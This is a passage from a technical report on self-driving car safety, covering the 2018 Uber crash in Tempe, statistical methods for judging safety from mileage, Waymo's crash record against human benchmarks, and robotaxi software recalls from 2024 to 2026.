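| A one-second delay, then no hard braking unless it would prevent the crash | Written logic, chosen deliberately | A review of what happens if the operator doesn't react |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Design of the whole vehicle | The same review |

The NTSB doesn't describe the classifier's design, though it says that developers of automated driving rely on machine learning. It is also unclear how much the requirements contributed to the classifier's errors. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not take into account. In another, it writes that the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not assign them the goal of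 crossing away from a crosswalk. If the first account is right, the classification error came partly from the requirements.

Discarding the past positions only partly explains the wrong predictions. The software kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so it had about a second of usable positions, during which she walked almost 2 metres sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The assigned goal apparently outweighed her measured movement, so keeping the full history might not have corrected the predictions without also changing the goals.

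Uber's braking rules removed most of the remaining chance to reduce the harm. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. From a steady speed, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a rough calculation, even if braking within these limits had begun at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at over 30 mph, compared with a little over 20 mph under the faster build-up that Uber later allowed.

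### A known case missing from the design

A specification for pedestrian data can omit a dangerous case, just as the stop-sign example's list of conditions left out snow. If it listed only pedestrians on crosswalks, a dataset could pass every check without a single image of someone pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block. The NTSB did not report on Uber's training data, so the Tempe crash is not direct proof of this. The documented omission was in the software's design, but a data requirement derived from that design could easily have had the same gap.

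Better training data could have corrected only part of the failure. Data from real roads often contain cases that nobody listed. Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. A classifier trained on recordings of those drives might well have learned to recognise such people, but the written rules would still not have assigned them the goal of crossing.

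Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for situations in which developers cannot fully specify what a system should do. This applies to the appearance of a pedestrian, but it is a poor excuse for Uber's failure to include pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks in the software's requirements. The case was common, and Uber knew about it. The company had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect such pedestrians. The median at the crash site had four signs telling people not to cross there, but also a brick pattern that looked like a path. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg said in a separate statement that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 per cent in the dark.

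Reviewers usually check whether the data cover the specification. This case suggests also using recordings and operators' reports to check whether the specification covers what happened on the road. That would have exposed the gap in Tempe, though it can't reveal situations the fleet has never encountered. Written rules about which road users can collide have since had other gaps. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a Cruise robotaxi predicted that the paths of a pedestrian and another car would intersect but did not account for a possible collision between them.

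### What inspection could have found

The rule that discarded Herzberg's past positions was conventional software. In simplified form, it amounts to this:

```
if new_class != old_class:
    past_positions = []
```

Two tests, one in which the object's class changes and one in which it stays the same, give full branch coverage. Both would pass, because the code does what its author intended. The intended behavior is itself wrong, so a reviewer has to ask what happens to an object whose class changes several times a second. A simple test could have shown this without a neural network. The tester simulates an object crossing the road at walking speed, switches its class every few tenths of a second, and checks whether the software predicts a collision.

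This test is easier to think of after the crash than before it. Discarding old positions is harmless if the class rarely changes, and only measurements of the classifier can show how often it does. The reviewer of the written code therefore needs evidence about the learned component, which ordinary test scores may not supply. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue that scores calculated frame by frame miss such changes. It proposes requirements that cover many frames, for example that every new object gets a class within one second and keeps it until the object disappears. A program can check this rule on recorded drives without human labels. In one street recording, the check would flag a cyclist whom a detector relabelled as a pedestrian within a tenth of a second.

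In Tempe, the software broke this rule 4.2 seconds before the impact, when it changed the object's classification from "other" to "vehicle". The rule would also have flagged any similar changes on earlier drives. However, it would not catch a classification that is wrong but never changes, such as when the software labels a person as a vehicle from start to finish.

Object classes that change during tracking remain a problem in newer systems. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports the correct class for 47 of 48 tracked objects, but it scores each object by the class it had for most of its track, so an object can change class repeatedly and still count as correct. The paper suggests giving the classifier a memory of earlier classes to make its output steadier.

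McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach*, argue that developers should supplement existing safety processes for machine learning rather than abandon them. The Tempe crash supports this view. Engineers could have found the discarded positions, the delay and the limits on braking by reading the code or its requirements, but not from evidence about training data. Reading the code would not have shown them how the classifier responds to a woman with a bicycle.

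### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 5 seconds later. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

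The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture for several contributing factors, including inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and the operator had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Like the SMIRK team, Uber accepted a greater risk of the car not braking because a person could brake instead, but Uber had evidence that some of its operators were not watching.

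Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. In a separate track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

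Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with the victim's family out of court (Ryan, 2024, *What's my role?*).

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | Past positions discarded | Past positions kept |
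| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Emergency | One-second delay; no hard braking unless it prevents the crash | No delay; hard braking even if it only reduces the impact |
| Build-up of braking | 5 m/s² each second | 20 m/s² each second |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Crew | One operator, videos rarely checked | Two operators, with a camera that warns the driver and informs a supervisor |
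| Test area | Five routes in the Tempe area, up to 45 mph | One-mile loop in Pittsburgh, up to 25 mph |
| Safety management | No safety department | Separate department and a formal system under development |

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but that result applies only to speeds up to 25 mph. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, some of the changes were planned before the crash.

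Uber also ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The sensors had therefore recorded enough information for other software to prevent the collision. But the result is weak evidence that the new version is safe, because the engineers knew the case when they made the changes, and a single rerun cannot show how the software handles other cases missing from its requirements.

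The NTSB recommended that Uber finish its safety management system, which should cover policy, risk management, continual checks on whether the precautions work, and training. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads and to evaluate the reports. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they will manage crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before testing begins. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

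## Counting miles: Waymo's driverless record

Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven about 560,000 miles on their test loop without killing anyone. That was too short a test to show whether they were as safe as human drivers, because Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death. Even a car with 100 times the average death rate would have a 54 per cent chance of covering 560,000 miles without a death. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven nearly 500 times as far with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to measure how often its cars have serious crashes, but not how often they have fatal ones.

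### The mileage formula

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of *r* failures per mile, and its failures are independent. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a failure is then exp(−*rm*). If a tester sees no failure in *m* miles, they can rule out every rate at which this chance would be below 5 per cent. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, those are the rates above 3/*m*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million miles therefore takes about 3 million miles without a failure. This confidence level means that a car that fails more often would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time, not that this particular car has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

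In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is no worse. They also calculated the distances for more ambitious claims and for more frequent events:

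| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

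At the distances in the last row, a car that really is 20 per cent better has an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. The distances are long because the car's rate is close to the human rate. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99, and chance alone typically moves such counts by about 10 either way. For a 5 per cent improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

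Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. But it accumulates those miles in commercial service, after the release that the evidence was supposed to justify.

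The same arithmetic appears in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake. The brake must not trigger by mistake more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, then calculate how far test cars must drive to show that false braking is rarer. The calculation assumes a constant rate and independent events. The paper also reviews the known ways of shortening the test and finds that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

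### What a clean record can prove

Engineers had met this problem long before driverless cars, in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer may conclude from a period of perfect operation. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

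*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

For *t* = *t*₀ this is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and a 9 per cent chance of working for another 10,000. Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch a system work for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of working for another billion.

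The formula also applies to miles. If Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles without a certain kind of failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that it will occur in the next 271 million. At its present pace, the fleet will drive that distance in less than a year and a half.

An observer can expect more only with evidence from outside the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe before testing that the system will reach a million. A developer's past successes could support such a belief, but only weakly. After *n* successes in *n* similar projects, with no other knowledge, the probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes give 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that anyone could measure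 how similar two software projects are.

Later writers often cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with test results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. When failures are rare, the results change the probabilities little, so the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few assessors could defend a complete set. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only a belief that they can defend. The method then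 considers all the starting probabilities consistent with that belief and finds those that lead to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers and has no view on the remaining 10 per cent. In the least favourable case, that 10 per cent belongs to a car only just worse than human drivers, because a much worse one would probably have killed someone during the test. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target rate, *p* the human rate and *n* the number of miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

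θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)].

After 69 million miles, the good car would have had a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the bad one a 47 per cent chance. The assessor's confidence therefore rises from 90 per cent to 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95 per cent. This takes a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence in the target needs 476 million miles to reach 95 per cent.

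By the same formula, a single death would raise the distance the confident assessor needs from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so the assessor's belief allows for an almost perfect car. Because such a car would practically never be in a fatal crash, one death is very strong evidence that the car being assessed is not that safe.

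The 90 per cent is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. But if such a subsystem relies on learned perception to determine when to stop, conventional methods cannot verify it. Past successes do not help much either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90 per cent would take eight earlier systems that all met the target. Showing from mileage alone that even one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

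An assessor also needs more miles when the car moves to a new city. Suppose the confident assessor has seen 69 million miles without a death in one city and is 99 per cent sure that the car will be no less safe in another. The assessor then needs a further 19 million miles without a death in the second city, or 170 million if only 80 per cent sure.

A driving record that lacks detail can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor who treats them all alike may conclude that a modest amount of further driving will make up for one failure. In one example, an assessor who distinguishes the types needs about 1,000 times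 as much driving. Under weaker assumptions about the monitor, no amount of further driving is enough.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The rounded rate is too imprecise to give the exact number of crashes, which matters most for the statistics. Waymo also reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had 3.

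Even with only three serious crashes, the data are enough to rule out a rate near the human one. The exact 95 per cent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts Waymo's rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. That is 85 to 99 per cent below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. The difference would no longer be statistically significant if the benchmark were more than 6 times too high.

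For each area, the last column gives the chance that drivers who crash at the human rate would have had as few serious crashes as Waymo did. This chance is calculated from the published percentages.

| Area | Million miles | Expected | Happened | Chance for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | Practically nil |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.004% |
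| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo's page shows a 100 per cent reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of the same result. San Francisco accounts for over half of the expected crashes but less than a third of the miles, so the overall figure depends mostly on how well the benchmark fits that area.

In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92 per cent reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent over 220 million. Both figures also imply three serious crashes, so the last 100 million miles apparently added none.

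But data for the newest months may be incomplete. A crash enters this category only when police report someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal, and Waymo lists the case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report before publication. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 on a collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, that seriously injured a driver. Phoenix's only counted crash is presumably a fatal one in nearby Tempe the year before, so the Scottsdale crash seems to be missing, either because police rated the injuries lower or because their report had not arrived. Adding five such cases to the count would still leave a reduction of 86 per cent.

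### Deaths alone

The record cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

News reports allow a rough check. The first death was in San Francisco in January 2025, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second was in Tempe in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the record's dates and areas. A car hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man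 dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a review by the law firm Reyes Law, also counts three fatal crashes through August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them.

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 3 deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two fatal crashes, and drivers at the national rate would have a 43 per cent chance of two or fewer over the same distance. The confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so its true rate could be a twelfth of the national one or more than twice as high. The comparison is also crude because the national rate dates from 2013, includes motorways and country roads, and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

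Conservative Bayesian inference does not justify the claim either. With Zhao and colleagues' assumptions and two fatal crashes, the confident assessor would need about 3 billion miles. The lowest fatal crash rate they allow is unrealistic here, because even a perfect car can be hit from behind. If the assessor assumes at least one fatal crash per billion miles and lowers the target to ten times safer than human drivers, the distance falls to about 560 million miles, still twice what Waymo has driven. If the assessor has no prior belief, a car that halves the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving it, which would take Waymo roughly seven more years at its present pace.

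### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figure of 0.21 comes from police crash reports and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little so far. Waymo's researchers then have to make the human and Waymo data comparable.

The human crash rates used as a benchmark for Waymo count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own cars' crashes and miles, so its rate is comparable to the per-driver figure. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's rate with the lower number would make it look almost twice as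 bad.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for location, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. Suppose a city has 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and residents do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city's average is 3. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, the rate human drivers would average with that mix of driving. Waymo makes this calculation with small map cells and publishes the data for them. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage.

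The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. Waymo therefore raises its benchmark for crashes with any injury by nearly half, to 3.77 per million miles, compared with Waymo's own rate of 0.67. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, so the adjustment cannot have inflated the 95 per cent reduction in those crashes.

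### Criticism and Waymo's replies

Waymo's researchers chose these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the underlying data. Outsiders have begun making their own comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered crashes that people would typically report to the police, so its figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82 per cent for injuries. It also used older data, from 2021 to 2024.

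The institute criticised the federal reporting system more than the company. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records before they could compare anything. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that robotaxi companies report minor damage more faithfully than ordinary drivers do, and that expensive sensors raise the cost of small scrapes above the reporting threshold. Both effects make robotaxis look worse than they are, but much less so for serious injuries.

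Critics can also object that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. A rough calculation suggests that the objection does not overturn the result. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Removing 41 per cent of the 58 expected serious crashes, while still counting the drunk drivers' miles, leaves 34. Waymo's three would still be 91 per cent fewer, or 74 per cent fewer at the unfavourable end of the interval.

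Comparing Waymo's cars with newer cars is also a stricter test than comparing them with all vehicles. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

Some of Waymo's cars drive empty between rides, when nobody inside can be hurt, which could lower the injury count. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. This is a good answer for injuries in general but a less complete one for serious injuries, which airbag counts do not measure. Still, empty cars alone could hardly account for a nineteenfold difference.

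A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without being part of it, and this criticism is harder to answer. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data treat human drivers the same way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, based on 78 federal reports of crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway. The SUV hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeway crashes, so it would omit this one, and it would also omit it if nothing touched the Waymo. Police data would have omitted a human driver in the Waymo's place too, but robotaxis may provoke such crashes more or less often than people do, and the difference would not appear in either set of data.

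### Crashes and perception

In the Scottsdale crash, the Waymo was stopped at a red light at 2:53 a.m. when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. If the police rated the driver's injuries as incapacitating, this counts as a serious Waymo crash, although no perception system could have done much to prevent it. Of the roughly 183 crashes with any injury in Waymo's record, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions is 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

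Crash counts also leave out most perception errors. If the software overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back, or if lidar detects someone the cameras missed, there is no crash to count. The crash rate therefore reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its braking and how cautiously it drives, as well as the behaviour of everyone around it. That is the right measure for passengers and pedestrians, but a developer who uses the same perception software with fewer sensors or at higher speeds cannot assume the same crash rate. How to calculate crash rates from component errors is also unsolved. Salako and Muhammad note that their own examples do not yet connect a classifier's failure rate to the safety of the vehicle.

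Waymo's pedestrian figure is the one most closely related to perception. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. The interval for this reduction is 84 to 97 per cent, which is strong evidence that the cars rarely fail to notice ordinary pedestrians in time. It is much weaker evidence about unusual pedestrians. If 1 in 100 of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure uses a wheelchair, human drivers would have had about one crash that injured a wheelchair user over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers, there would be a 16 per cent chance that they had injured none.

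The record also combines many versions of the software, while the mileage formula assumes one constant rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and that it uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether each new version is ready. Its fleet is now large enough to test single versions to some extent. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could show that a version's serious-crash rate is below the human benchmark after three and a half weeks without a serious crash. To show the same for deaths, it would have to keep the version in use unchanged for 16 months.

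All five areas have little or no snow, so the record contains no evidence about driving in snow, and more miles in the same places would not provide any. In Sahu and Carlan's experiment, snow raised a stop-sign recogniser's miss rate tenfold.

Even within those places, the software could have many undiscovered faults despite a low total crash rate. Suppose it has 100 faults, each of which causes a serious crash once in 10 billion miles. Together they cause one every 100 million miles, about the rate that Waymo reports. In 271 million miles, two or three of the faults would have caused a crash and the rest would still be unknown. Repairing those two or three would lower the crash rate by only 2 or 3 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini cite real software with a similar pattern, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of operation. If Waymo's fleet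 grew to ten times its present size, the 100 faults in this example would cause a serious crash every two and a half weeks, and at first nearly every crash would be of a kind the fleet had never had before.

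## Failures found after release: robotaxi recalls from 2024 to 2026

Some faults of this kind become public one at a time, through safety recalls. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually a software update, which the company has often installed on every car before it files the report. The recall total includes every car that had the faulty software, even if only a few malfunctioned.

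The table covers the main recalls by Waymo and by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Its last column separates failures of perception from failures of prediction (forecasting what other road users will do) and planning (choosing the car's path and speed). This classification is partly inference, because Waymo left the report form's field for the cause empty or marked it as not reported in all six of its reports listed here up to June 2026.

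| Recall | Company | Vehicles | What the cars did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Prediction |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Perception and map |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Perception or planning |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Moved off beside a fallen person | Perception |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Passed school buses after stopping or slowing for them | Prediction, which misled planning |
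| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Drove on into floodwater | Planning |
| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Perception, planning or both |
| July 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Drove into a smoky fire scene | Perception |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes again | Perception or planning |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Perception or planning |

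### What went wrong on the road

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes such an encounter as "exceptionally rare", but any Waymo that encountered the pickup was likely to make the same mistake. The mileage formula assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true of cars with identical software.

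The utility pole shows how many things may have to coincide. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge around it.
2. The perception system gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
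3. It was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else near it would have made the car steer away.

If each of the four conditions held independently for one pole in ten, all four would hold for one pole in 10,000. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) speculates that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, so even a test in the same alley might have missed the fault.

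The perception system had evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. Waymo described a similar failure in the flood recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A test that measured only the detection rate would count both the pole and the water as successes.

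The two Zoox recalls are closer to simple detection failures. In June 2026, an empty Zoox entered a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard, stopped, and reversed with help from a remote operator. Zoox told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the update improved an existing ability to detect smoke. A system can therefore fail in a condition its developer has planned for if that condition is severe enough. The previous week, the top US vehicle safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

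The other Zoox recall followed a collision in San Francisco in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that, below 0.5 metres per second, the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. People in that position would make up a tiny fraction of any ordinary test set, if they appeared at all.

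Waymo vehicles had 16 collisions with barriers such as chains and gates between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, and Waymo does not separate the two causes. Unlike the failure with the towed pickup, this was a recurring weakness, and Waymo says it was already working on it when NHTSA began to investigate.

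Waymo has recalled its cars twice for entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on the same day in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing a fix on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

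The first incident in the second recall came at least 14 weeks later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways nationwide. Waymo had no permanent fix at the end of November.

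Waymo filed the hand-signal recall at the same time, and an update for that fault had already reached the cars, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. To obey an officer at a junction, a car has to recognise that the person is directing traffic, read the gesture, and give it priority over a green light. A mistake in any of these steps would look the same to a bystander, but each step needs a different test.

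Recalls are an incomplete list of faults because companies and regulators disagree about what counts as a defect. Zoox (2025) told NHTSA its preliminary view that two issues it had already fixed were not defects, then filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position". Recall counts therefore depend partly on a company's willingness to file and on pressure from NHTSA, which makes them a poor measure of whose software is safer.

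### The school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until children have finished getting on or off. Waymo's cars could do this, and they also had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

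The feature was not new, but an example with invented numbers shows how the change could have worked. Suppose the car moves off when its confidence that it is blocking a bus exceeds 50 per cent. If the old prediction software gave a confidence of 40 per cent for a bus that was loading children, and the new software gave 60 per cent, the car would have stayed where it was before the update and driven on after it, even though the rule was the same.

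| Date | Event |
|---|---|
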